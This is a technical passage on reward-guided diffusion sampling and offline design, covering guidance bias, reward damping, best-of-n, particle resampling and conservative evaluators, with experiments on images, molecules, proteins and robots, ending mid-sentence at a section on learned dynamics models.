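At $\kappa = 1$, the tilted distribution moves the mean two thirds of the way to the peak. The one-sample version moves it past the peak and leaves less than half as much variance. These formulas assume very small sampling steps, so the random errors of successive draws average out and only the bias remains. They also assume that the sampler adds enough fresh noise to make the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Practical samplers add less noise, so they move the mean too little and leave too much variance, which partly offsets the bias.

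The evaluator's score is the true objective here, so the higher score is real and this isn't over-optimisation in the usual sense. However, the samples end up further from the base model. With $\mu = 0$, $s = 1$, $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, exact tilting gives an average score of −1.33 at a KL divergence of 2.2 nats, while one-sample guidance gives −0.19 at 5.8 nats. Exact tilting would also reach −0.19 at $\lambda \approx 4.5$, with a divergence of 4.4 nats. So one-sample guidance behaves like much stronger guidance and adds 1.4 nats of divergence without improving the score. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. It hurts users when the evaluator measures only part of what they want and the base model has to supply the rest.

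### Where the bias comes from

With one sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave $\lambda r(x_0^{(1)})$. For a smooth evaluator, the average gradient over many draws is then the gradient of $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t]$, which is the regression guidance of the previous section.

Let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the clean sample given $x_t$. Up to terms that don't depend on $x_t$, regression uses $-\lambda(m-a)^2$, whereas the exact quantity is

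$$h_t(x_t) = -\frac{\lambda\,(m-a)^2}{1+2\lambda v}.$$

One-sample guidance is too strong by a factor of $1 + 2\lambda v$. At $\kappa = 1$, this factor is 3 in pure noise and falls to 1 as the sample becomes clean. The exact average depends mostly on the clean samples that land near the peak by chance, so moving $m$ has less effect on this average while the clean sample is still uncertain.

The bias depends on the evaluator. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) proves that it is zero for a Gaussian base model and a linear evaluator, at any $k$. In the previous section's example, where 1% of samples scored 10 and the rest 0, regression was ten times too weak at the start rather than too strong.

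More samples correct the bias very slowly. Write each draw as $x_0^{(i)} = m + \sqrt{v}\,\varepsilon_i$ with $\varepsilon_i$ standard normal. The estimated guidance term is then proportional to

$$(a - m) - \sqrt{v}\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are proportional to $e^{\lambda r(x_0^{(i)})}$ and sum to one. The second part is the correction. For it to be large enough, the weighted average of the $\varepsilon_i$ has to equal $2\lambda\sqrt{v}\,(a-m)/(1+2\lambda v)$. But a weighted average can't exceed the largest draw, and the largest of $k$ standard normal draws averages at most $\sqrt{2\log k}$. If $\lambda = v = 1$ and $m$ is 5 away from the peak, the average has to reach 3.3, which takes at least 260 samples. At a distance of 10 it takes at least 4.5 billion.

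Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a version of this for finished samples: the output with $k$ samples differs from the output with one by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. The constant doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. The theorem limits what extra samples can achieve, but it doesn't determine how far 8 or 32 of them fall short in a given case. Close to the peak, a few may be enough.

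Estimators that use only the evaluator's scores, and not its gradients, have the same difficulty but the opposite result. *Steepest Guidance* measures their bias using a standard normal base model, the evaluator $r(x) = x$ and $\lambda = 5$. In this case, when clean sample and noise are mixed in equal parts, the exact term needs a weighted average of 3.5, but the largest of 32 draws averages only 2.1. A score-only estimate from 32 samples is therefore at least 40% too weak on average. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that rare high-scoring samples can also make estimates from few samples very noisy.

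### Damping the guidance strength

Since the error in the Gaussian case is a known factor, one can divide it out. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace $\lambda$ at each step with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda v}, \qquad v = \frac{s^2\sigma_t^2}{a_t^2 s^2 + \sigma_t^2}.$$

For a Gaussian base model with the same variance in every direction, this "reward damping" makes one-sample guidance exact without extra computation. Using a smaller constant $\lambda$ instead would not make it exact. With $s = 1$ and a target of $\lambda = 1$, one-sample guidance with $\lambda = 0.44$ moves the mean the right distance but leaves a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.55$, the variance is right, but the mean moves 0.77 of the way instead of 0.67.

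For real models $v$ is unknown, so the user has to tune $s$. Kim, Lee and colleagues derive a similar schedule differently in *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models*. They score the predicted clean sample, bound the error of the resulting guidance term by the uncertainty in $x_0$ given $x_t$, and multiply the term by $a_t^4/(a_t^4 + c\,\sigma_t^4)$, where $c$ must also be tuned. Their factor goes to zero in pure noise, whereas the damped strength never falls below $\lambda/(1+2\kappa)$.

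Both schedules weaken guidance in the early steps. This suits a single broad peak, but not the example with the rare score of 10, where early guidance was already too weak.

Damping also doesn't fix every shortcut. *How to Guide Your Flow* replaces the random draw with the single clean sample that the deterministic sampler would reach from $x_t$. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate that, at $\lambda = s = 1$, this moves the mean 96% of the way but leaves only 0.2% of the variance. They show that no schedule for $\lambda$ can correct both the pull on the mean and the loss of variance.

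### The tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. One evaluator was the average blueness of the picture, a fixed rule that can't be wrong about blueness. Undamped guidance towards it removed the orange from a fox's fur and, in another picture, removed the requested artist or candles. With damping, the sweater and the background turned blue while the fox stayed orange. Guidance by ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, left out the brush requested in a picture of an archaeologist, and damping restored it. Damping did at least as well as using eight samples per step, with an eighth of the computation per step.

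These comparisons are visual, with four images per setting and no human ratings. They are also weak evidence that the bias described in the theory caused the damage. The experiments rescaled each estimated guidance vector to length one for numerical stability. In the Gaussian theory with equal variances, the exact and one-sample vectors differ only in length, so this rescaling removes the error that damping is meant to correct.

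Damping may have helped only because it weakened the guidance. Most of the damped runs used $\lambda = 100$ and $s = 0.1$, which keeps $\lambda_t$ at about 33 for the first half of sampling. In four of the six tests of this kind, every undamped run used a strength of 50 or more.

### Missing the better mode

Many base models have separate modes, which are clusters of likely samples with little in between. Exact guidance takes distant modes into account, because a mode with a high score has an exponentially large weight in the average of $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$, even if samples rarely land in it. A few samples from $x_t$ usually all land in the nearest mode, so they give no information about a better one elsewhere.

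Dandapanthula and Boffi's example is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on $-\mu$ and $\mu$. Every negative sample scores $-R$ and every other sample scores 0. The tilted distribution puts $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$ of its samples on the non-negative side, or 99.3% at $\lambda R = 5$. Guidance with any finite $k$ puts half of them there. The score is flat on both sides of the jump, so the gradient through each sample is zero and the sampler receives no guidance.

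An evaluator with a jump is an extreme case. When the evaluator was smooth and peaked inside one of the modes, one-sample guidance did favour that mode in their simulation. The average guidance then still pulls towards a distant mode, but the pull is proportional to that mode's score rather than exponential in it, and it comes from rare draws that land between the modes.

Best-of-$n$ can find the better mode. If $n$ independent runs each have an even chance of ending on the good side, the best of them lies there with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. In simulation, the best of 8 was on the good side 99.6% of the time. But this probability doesn't depend on $\lambda$. At $\lambda R = 1$ the tilted distribution has only 73% of its samples on the good side, so the best of 8 lands there far too often and $n = 2$ would be about right.

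An image test shows how much of the gain in the evaluator's score can come from best-of-$n$. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the evaluator was a small vision-language model asked whether "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. The table gives its average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | Single image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
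| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one sample | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight samples | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

One-sample guidance appears to have lowered the score it was meant to raise, although the margins of error are wide. When only the best of 16 samples was counted, all four methods scored about the same, including the one without guidance.

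The same evaluator picked and graded the images, so the last column also reflects selection for the evaluator's errors. Best-of-$n$ introduces this selection whenever the evaluator is learned. Choosing $n$ by its estimated value can also select for errors in the estimate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) simulates a developer who picks $n$, up to 256, using a direct estimate of the true value. Moderate errors in that estimate did no harm. With the largest error tested, the developer chose 256 in all 300 repetitions, and the result was worse than a single draw every time.

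### Which evaluators make exact tilting intractable

These failures come from approximations. The hardness proofs mentioned in the first section make it unlikely that an efficient exact method exists for every evaluator, so the question is which evaluators allow one. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) answers this for evaluators of degree at most two, and *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the answer to other convex evaluators. In both papers, the base model can be any bounded model, and its score function is exact.

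| Evaluator | Sampling from the tilted distribution |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | Efficient |
| Convex, depends on few directions | Efficient |
| Convex quadratic in many directions | Intractable in the worst case |
| Concave quadratic, even in one direction | Intractable in the worst case |

"Intractable" here means that an efficient sampler would also solve every problem in the class NP, which almost all computer scientists think impossible.

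For a linear evaluator $r(x) = b \cdot x$, the score function of the noisy tilted distribution has a closed form:

$$\nabla \log p_{\lambda,t}(x) = \frac{\lambda b}{a_t} + \nabla \log p_t\!\left(x + \frac{\lambda\sigma_t^2}{a_t}\,b\right).$$

The sampler only has to evaluate the base model at a shifted point, without looking ahead, but the shift can be very large. With $\lambda = 5$, $b$ of length one and $a_t = 0.1$, it is about 50. The noisy samples of a typical model lie within a few units of zero in that direction, so a real network has not been trained on points that far away. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) uses the same idea for data whose entries are ±1, and randomly rescales the training data so that the network also learns the distant points.

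Linear tilts are building blocks for convex evaluators. If $z$ is standard normal, then

$$e^{(w\cdot x)^2/2} = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[e^{z\,(w\cdot x)}\right],$$

so a tilt by a convex quadratic in one direction is a mixture of linear tilts. For other convex functions, the second paper builds a slightly higher function out of tangent planes, samples from the corresponding mixture, and rejects some samples to correct the difference. If the function depends on $k$ directions, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and matters within a radius $R$, this takes up to $(1+4LR)^k$ planes. For $L = 1$ and $R = 5$, that is 441 planes in two directions and about $10^{13}$ in ten.

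The proof for concave evaluators uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether $d$ whole numbers $w_1, \dots, w_d$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let the base model set each $x_i$ to +1 or −1 at random, which assigns each number to a group, and let the evaluator be $-(d+5)(w \cdot x)^2$. An equal split scores 0 and has weight 1. Any other split has weight at most $e^{-(d+5)}$, and there are fewer than $2^d$ of these, so their total weight is below 0.005. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution therefore produces an equal split more than 99% of the time, and a good sampler for it would solve the partition problem.

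The construction needs very large numbers $w_i$, because the partition problem is easy for small ones. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method whose running time grows with the size of the evaluator's coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues think such a method is unlikely. Not every concave case is hard. For example, Dandapanthula and Boffi's evaluator is a concave quadratic, and with a Gaussian base model its tilt has a simple formula. Learned evaluators are generally neither convex nor concave, so efficient sampling isn't guaranteed for them.

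Guided sampling with a concave evaluator becomes tractable if closeness to the base model is measured by Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues consider this distance, which measures how far samples have to move. The sampler draws a sample from the base model and moves it to the point with the best trade-off between the evaluator's score and the squared distance moved. That point is easy to find when the evaluator is concave.

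In their illustration, the base distribution has modes at −2 and 2, and the evaluator peaks at 2. Tilting shifts probability from the left mode to the right one. The Wasserstein version moves every sample halfway towards 2, so the left mode ends up around 0, where the base density is only about 3% of its peak. A learned evaluator may have had little training data there. Both papers also leave open how errors in the score function affect these methods.

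### Resampling a population

The particle methods mentioned in the first section, also called sequential Monte Carlo, do not need the evaluator's gradient. They generate samples, called particles, in parallel. At checkpoints they estimate how well each particle will score, copy the promising ones and drop the others. Fresh noise then makes the copies diverge. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (2026) traces the use of these methods in diffusion models to the Twisted Diffusion Sampler of 2023 and Feynman-Kac steering of 2025.

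In the standard version, a particle's weight at a checkpoint is $e^{\lambda(\text{new estimate} - \text{old estimate})}$. Over a run, the exponents add up to $\lambda r(x_0)$, however poor the intermediate estimates are. With enough particles, the output follows the tilted distribution, including the correct share of each mode at each $\lambda$, which best-of-$n$ doesn't provide. Gradient guidance can also move particles between checkpoints, with reweighting to correct the guidance error, as in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026).

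The number of particles needed can be very large. If 1% of the base model's samples score well, there is an 85% chance that none of 16 unguided particles will. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that when the target lies far from the base model, most particles start in poor regions and the computation spent on them is wasted.

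The opposite problem occurs when a single particle takes over the population. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows a population of images that have become nearly identical. A better way of drawing copies helps a little. Suppose one of 100 particles holds half the total weight and should get 50 copies. If the method draws each copy independently, the number varies by about 5 either way. The systematic resampling in *VASR* (2026) uses one shared random shift for all the draws, which keeps the number within 1 of 50. Half the population still consists of copies of one particle, so *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) moves the copies apart with extra random steps that leave the target distribution unchanged.

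Some particle methods do not return a sample from the tilted distribution. At each checkpoint, *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses the smallest guidance strength that brings the estimated average score up to a chosen target. It then returns only the highest-scoring image, so the final step is best-of-$n$ again.

### Drawing the samples once

LiDAR, a method by Kim, Shin and colleagues, reuses the same few samples at every step instead of drawing new ones. It first generates a few clean images with a fast, rough version of the sampler, and the evaluator scores each of them once. By the identity in the previous section, the exact guidance term is the difference between two averages of $x_0$, one of them weighted by $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$. LiDAR computes both averages over the stored images, giving each image more weight the more likely it is to have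 produced $x_t$. No gradient passes through the evaluator, so the evaluator doesn't have to be differentiable, and the sampler can't follow adversarial gradients.

With the image generator SDXL, LiDAR matched a recent gradient method on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, and ran 9.5 times faster. Even three stored images, each made in three steps, improved the results substantially.

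The guidance can only pull towards images in the store. If 1% of the base model's samples are good, a store of three images contains a good one about 3% of the time. An image the evaluator overrates attracts the sample just as a good one does. As the noise falls, both averages settle on whichever stored image is closest to $x_t$, and their difference vanishes. LiDAR therefore steers the sample to a region early in sampling and leaves the details to the base model.

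## Designs that fall outside the evaluator's training data

LiDAR stays near its stored images, but designers usually want something better than all the proteins, molecules or materials they have measured (for example, a few thousand). New measurements during the search would help, but they can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In offline design, also called offline model-based optimisation, the designer fits an evaluator to a fixed set of measured designs and then searches for a design with a higher score than any of them. This search tends to end off-support, where few or no measurements constrain the evaluator.

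### Why the search finds overestimates

In a two-coordinate example, every measured design has $x_2 = 0$, like the earlier samples on the horizontal axis. The true objective is $x_1 - 5x_2^2$, so a nonzero $x_2$ lowers it. Training has produced the evaluator $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which scores every measured and held-out design exactly because they all lie on the axis. Any other coefficient of $x_2$ would fit these designs equally well, so its value depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's initial weights.

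Now start at the origin and follow the evaluator's gradient.

| Distance moved | Gain predicted by the evaluator | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | −2.2 |

If training had produced −0.5 instead, the gradient would have led to negative $x_2$, with the same result. The evaluator's error is positive on one side of the axis and negative on the other, and gradient ascent always moves toward the positive side. Errors that average to zero over random directions therefore become overestimates along the direction of search.

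A random held-out set can't reveal this, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Training on the worse designs and testing on the better ones is more informative, but it only tests a step as large as the gap between the two groups. Choosing a smoother evaluator, as is done for classifiers, doesn't help in this example, because a straight line is already as smooth as possible.

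### How the shortfall grows with the target

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, analyse steering by a target value instead of a guidance strength. They fit an evaluator $r$ to a small set of measured designs and use it to label a much larger unmeasured set. They then train a diffusion model to generate designs with a requested label, and set that label to a high value $a$.

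As in the example, the data lie in a subspace, here with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The true objective is $g(x) - h(x)$, where $g$ depends only on the part of the design inside the subspace and $h \geq 0$ is a penalty for leaving it. Let $P_a$ be the exact distribution of designs with label $a$, and $\hat{P}$ the distribution that the trained model actually generates. The average of $r$ under $P_a$ is $a$, so adding and subtracting the average of $g$ gives

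$$a - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[g - h] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{P_a}|r - g| \;+\; \big|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[g]\big| \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[h].$$

The left side is the shortfall, meaning the requested value minus the average true value of the generated designs. The terms on the right are the evaluator's error, the diffusion model's error inside the subspace, and the penalty for designs outside it.

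All of them can grow with $a$. For a linear $g$, Li and colleagues bound the evaluator error by a multiple of

$$\sqrt{a^2 + d}\;\sqrt{\frac{d\log n_2}{n_2}},$$

where $n_2$ is the number of measured designs and constants that depend on the spread of the data are left out. The second factor is the usual statistical error of a regression. The first accounts for distribution shift: the same evaluator is less accurate on designs with label $a$ because they lie further out than the measured ones.

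The bound on the diffusion model's error inside the subspace is proportional to $a$ while $a$ is below $d$, and to $a^2$ above it. This bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of unmeasured designs, so halving it takes 64 times as many designs. The bound on the average distance from the subspace also eventually grows in proportion to $a$, and how much harm that distance does depends on $h$.

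These are upper limits, so they allow the true value to fall but don't prove that it will. They also don't locate the turning point. In the paper's simulation, $d = 16$ and the true values inside the subspace have a standard deviation of 1. Taken literally, the limits would put the change from $a$ to $a^2$ at 16 standard deviations above the mean, but the theory doesn't specify the constants. In the simulation, the average true value first rose almost in line with the target, then fell as the generated designs moved further from the subspace.

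Li and colleagues found a similar result using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a different kind of objective. The true objective was an image network with a random final layer, and they trained an evaluator on its noisy scores for small photographs. Higher target values raised the evaluator's scores for generated images but also widened the gap between these scores and the true ones. At high targets, the pictures became more colourful and visibly worse.

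In a third test, a diffusion model generated movements for a simulated hopping robot. Their total reward fell once the requested reward exceeded 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400. Each recorded movement was labelled with its actual reward, so a learned evaluator's mistakes can't explain the decline. Designs with a rare label are hard to generate even when all the labels are correct.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable target, the average generated design is at least as good as the average measured one, provided that unmeasured designs far outnumber measured ones and the penalty for leaving the subspace is negligible. The proof does not guarantee a design better than the best measured one.

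### Molecules that only the evaluator rated highly

Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, measured overestimation in a search for drug-like molecules that would bind to a given protein and be unlike the training data. Their evaluator was a network trained on clean molecules to predict a combination of binding and ease of synthesis. The binding scores came from docking software, which simulates how a molecule fits into a protein.

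Because the predicted clean version of a half-denoised molecule may not resemble any real one, Nguyen and colleagues correct it before the evaluator scores it:

1. Predict the clean version of every molecule in a large batch.
2. Move these predictions towards clean molecules that the base model considers compatible with the noisy ones, while pushing them apart from each other so that they stay varied.
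3. Add noise to return them to the current noise level.
4. Predict the clean versions again and apply guidance.

The table gives the share of 3,000 generated molecules that were new, easy enough to make, drug-like and predicted by the docking software to bind better than the median known active molecule. The last column omits step 2.

| Target protein | Base model | Guided, no correction | Guided, full correction | Guided, noise step only |
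| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fa7 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 5ht1b | 4.7% | 0.03% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Jak2 | 1.2% | 0% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Parp1 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Without the correction, guidance was worse than no guidance for all four proteins. For Jak2, Nguyen and colleagues compared the evaluator's scores with the true ones during sampling. They plot the gap but don't give a number for it, and report that uncorrected guidance led the evaluator to overrate the molecules. Many of these molecules were new but hard to make and not drug-like. The correction kept the molecules closer to the evaluator's training data, so the evaluator scored them more accurately without being retrained.

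Most of the benefit came from predicting the clean molecule and adding noise again, which lets the base model repair the sample. The more elaborate step 2 added at most about one percentage point. The correction increased the running time by 85%, and the settings differed from protein to protein. The docking software only simulates binding, so none of these molecules is known to bind to a real protein.

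### Proteins that failed in the laboratory

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence and estimates how reliable that prediction is. In work published in 2022, researchers at the University of Washington designed proteins by changing random sequences step by step until AlphaFold confidently predicted well-defined structures for them. When the researchers tried to make these proteins in bacteria, many sequences yielded little or no soluble protein.

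They then kept the predicted structures but replaced the sequences using a second network, ProteinMPNN. This network had learned from known proteins which sequences go with a given structure. Far more of the redesigned proteins were soluble, and among those whose structures the researchers determined, some closely matched the designs.

So at least some of the structures were achievable, and the fault lay in the sequences the search had found for them. ProteinMPNN acted much like a base model, proposing sequences typical of real proteins with the required structure. However, AlphaFold's confidence measures how reliable a predicted structure is, not how soluble the protein is. The failures may therefore reflect an objective that omitted solubility, as well as AlphaFold's errors on unfamiliar sequences.

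### Training the evaluator to be pessimistic

The methods so far keep the search near designs in the training data. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) instead change the evaluator so that it gives low scores to the designs a search would exploit.

During training, they repeatedly take measured designs and improve each one by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator. This produces adversarial designs, which the evaluator may well overestimate. If $D$ is the distribution of measured designs and $\mu$ the distribution of adversarial ones, the training loss is

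$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[r(x)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[(r(x) - y)^2\right],$$

where $y$ is the measured value. The last term is ordinary regression. The first lowers the scores of adversarial designs and raises those of measured ones, so that the evaluator doesn't simply become pessimistic everywhere.

To find out what this does, hold the adversarial designs fixed and suppose the evaluator is flexible enough to set each score separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

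$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x] + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the evaluator subtracts 2 from the score of a design that is five times as common among the adversarial designs as among the measured ones. It adds 0.5 to the score of a measured design where no ascent ends. Where there are adversarial designs but no measured ones, the formula sets no lower limit on the score, and only the smoothness of the network limits the drop.

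The right $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the objective, and a designer without new measurements can't tune it. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ automatically so that, on average, adversarial designs score at most $\tau$ above measured ones. After rescaling the objective, they use $\tau = 0.5$ for all continuous tasks and $\tau = 2$ for all discrete ones. The final search starts from the best measured design and takes the same 50 steps, so it stays within the range where training has lowered the scores.

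They prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average score of designs found this way doesn't exceed their average true value. The proof assumes a simplified model of neural networks and a limit on how steep the true objective can be. Even then, the evaluator may overestimate individual designs or rank them wrongly.

The experiments used seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. The table compares the best measured design with the results of two methods that lack the conservative term: gradient ascent on one evaluator and gradient ascent on the average of several.

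| Task | Source of the "true" value | Best measured design | One evaluator | Average of several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superconductor | Random forest | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Ant robot's body | Simulator | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | Simulator | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Hopper robot's controller | Simulator | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| DNA binding (TF Bind 8) | Measurements | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
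| Fluorescent protein | Transformer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gene regulation (UTR) | ResNet | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Plain gradient ascent improved on the best measured design in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly only on the Ant robot, where the best of its 128 designs was far worse than one already in the data. Overestimation outside the training data therefore doesn't ruin every search, although scoring only the best of 128 designs hides many failures.

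The conservative evaluator was the only method to beat the best measured design in every task. Its average score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for averaging several evaluators and 0.750 for using a single one. About half of its lead over averaging came from the Hopper controller task, where Trabucco and colleagues report a score about 1.3 times the best earlier one. Conservatism made little difference on the three discrete tasks. On DNA binding, the conservative evaluator scored 0.945, which was slightly below plain gradient ascent but within the variation between runs.

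Conservative training also made the result depend less on when the search stopped. With an ordinary evaluator, a design's true value could fall as gradient ascent continued.

### When pessimism blocks improvement

The main objection to the conservative evaluator is that it penalises a real improvement far from the data as much as a spurious one. Its formula sets the penalty by how often the search reaches a design and how much data lies there, regardless of whether the design is bad.

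In *ROMO*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023) argue that excessive pessimism outside the training data matters most when a search has to start from mediocre designs, which happens when some inputs are fixed. For example, a boiler operator can't choose the temperature of the incoming air, and the best recorded settings may come from days when that temperature was different. The search then starts from poor settings for today's temperature, and the route to good ones may cross regions without data. If the evaluator is too pessimistic in those regions, gradient ascent stops early, even when good designs with plenty of data lie beyond them.

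Researchers tested this on a three-dimensional mathematical function with several peaks. They removed the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring points from a set of 12,000 random points, then improved low-scoring points while holding one coordinate fixed.

| Method | Average true value | Median true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.88 |
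| Conservative evaluator | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| ROMO | 1.82 | 2.29 |

Optimisation against the conservative evaluator often got stuck at points that were not even local peaks of the true function. Chen and colleagues suspect that excessive pessimism created false peaks in the evaluator, but they did not test this explanation separately. The conservative evaluator was still slightly better than the ordinary one on average.

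For each design, ROMO retrieves the most similar measured designs and combines their values into a reference prediction, instead of applying a general penalty. The combination can use negative weights, so it can extend a trend beyond the retrieved designs. ROMO then trains a second network, which takes only the design as input, to keep its predictions close to this reference and discourages them from being higher on average. Without the second network, the retrieved values would dominate the gradient, leaving little information about how to change the design.

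The advantage was much smaller in a practical problem, balancing load between mobile phone base stations. Normalised scores rose from 82.0 at the start to 93.2 with plain gradient ascent, 92.2 with the conservative evaluator and 94.4 with ROMO. The differences between the three methods are about as large as the variation between runs. For ordinary offline design, where the search can start from the best measured designs, Chen and colleagues expect excessive conservatism to do only minor harm, such as missing some better designs.

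### Benchmarks graded by learned models

Three of the seven tasks in the table of Trabucco and colleagues take their "true" values from a learned model. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kolli, 2023) describes two more tasks from the same benchmark collection. In one, a random forest trained on 1,093 molecules scores new molecules, and its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.79 with the measurements. In the other, TF Bind 10, the scores come from a table of binding strengths for all 1,048,576 DNA sequences of length 10. This table serves as exact ground truth in the benchmark, but a neural network produced its values. Across the two papers, learned models supply the true values for five of the nine tasks, simulators for three and laboratory measurements for one.

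The benchmark typically trains the evaluator on only the worse designs and the grading model on the full dataset, so the grading model has data on better designs. But a successful search goes beyond the full dataset too, and there the grading model is also extrapolating. A normalised score above 1 then means that the grading model, which is itself learned, has predicted a value higher than any measurement.

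Because the two models share training data, they may also share mistakes. A design that exploits a shared mistake counts as a success, as with the gold models that grade language-model outputs. A learned grading model can also give a low score to a design that would work. On the fluorescent protein task, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, so the task hardly distinguishes between them, perhaps because the grading model's predictions can't go much higher.

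TF Bind 8, the one task with laboratory measurements, is unusually easy. It has only 65,536 possible sequences, and about half of them were available for training in Kolli's experiments, so nearly all the rest differ only slightly from a sequence in that half. This may be why plain gradient ascent did so well on it. The simulated robots are a harder test whose true objective isn't learned, and conservative training helped most there.

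### Intervals that allow for the search

Instead of making the evaluator pessimistic, a designer can attach an interval to each prediction that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the evaluator is accurate. In the simplest version, the designer sets aside some measured designs, for example 99, and records the size of the evaluator's error on each. The 90th smallest error is then the half-width of a 90% interval. If a new design comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval contains its true value at least 90% of the time.

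Steered designs come from a different distribution, so the guarantee fails. If only the distribution of designs changes, and not the relation between a design and its measured value (covariate shift), one can weight each recorded error by how much more common its design is among steered designs than among measured ones. If the measured designs come from the base model, the weights for a tilted distribution are proportional to $e^{\lambda r(x)}$.

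The new design gets a weight too, but its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the new design holds more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% interval is infinitely wide. Take 99 set-aside designs with standard normal scores, and a new design with score $\lambda$, the average under the tilted distribution. Using the average for the sum of the 99 weights, the new design's share of the total weight is:

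| Guidance strength λ | Share of weight on the new design |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 48% |

At $\lambda = 3$, there is too little data near the new design to compute a finite 90% interval from the measured designs. A more accurate evaluator wouldn't make the interval finite, because the data would still be missing.

The calculation assumes that the designer fits the evaluator on one set of designs and records its errors on another. When measurements are scarce, designers would rather use all of them for both purposes. But then the data used to measure the errors also determine which designs the search proposes. This dependence is called feedback covariate shift, and ordinary weights don't account for it.

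A more elaborate version of the method does. For each possible value $y$ of the new design, the procedure is:

1. Add the new design to the data as if its measured value were $y$.
2. Leave out each design in turn, refit the evaluator to the others, and record its error on the design left out.
3. Weight this error by how likely a search based on the refitted evaluator would have been to propose the design left out, relative to its probability under the original distribution.
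4. Include $y$ in the interval unless the new design's error falls in the top 10% by weight.

Because this method treats the new design and the measured ones symmetrically, its interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, even with few measurements and a poor evaluator. It requires refitting the evaluator for every design and every candidate value, although some simple models allow shortcuts. The designer must also know the distribution of the measured designs and the probability that the search proposes each design. These may be available when the measured designs come from a random library with known frequencies, but rarely for a collection assembled from old experiments.

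The 90% coverage is an average over repeated datasets and designs, so the intervals can fail more often for the designs with the highest scores. If a designer generates 1,000 designs and makes only the one with the highest score, the weights must be based on the distribution of that top-scoring design. Weights based on a single random draw from the generator would make the interval too optimistic, for the same reason that best-of-$n$ selects overrated samples.

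## Plans scored by a learned simulator and carried out in the real one

An exact simulator measured the true objective for the simulated robots, and it allows an even cleaner comparison for plans. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints. Trying thousands of plans on the real system is usually too slow or risky, so a planner scores them with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Researchers can then run the chosen plan in the exact simulator from the same starting state and compare the result with the model's prediction.

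Write $s_j$ for the state after $j$ actions and $a_j$ for the next action, where $j$ counts steps of the plan and not noise levels. If $f$ is the true dynamics, $\hat f$ the learned dynamics and $R$ the reward at each step, the same plan has two scores:

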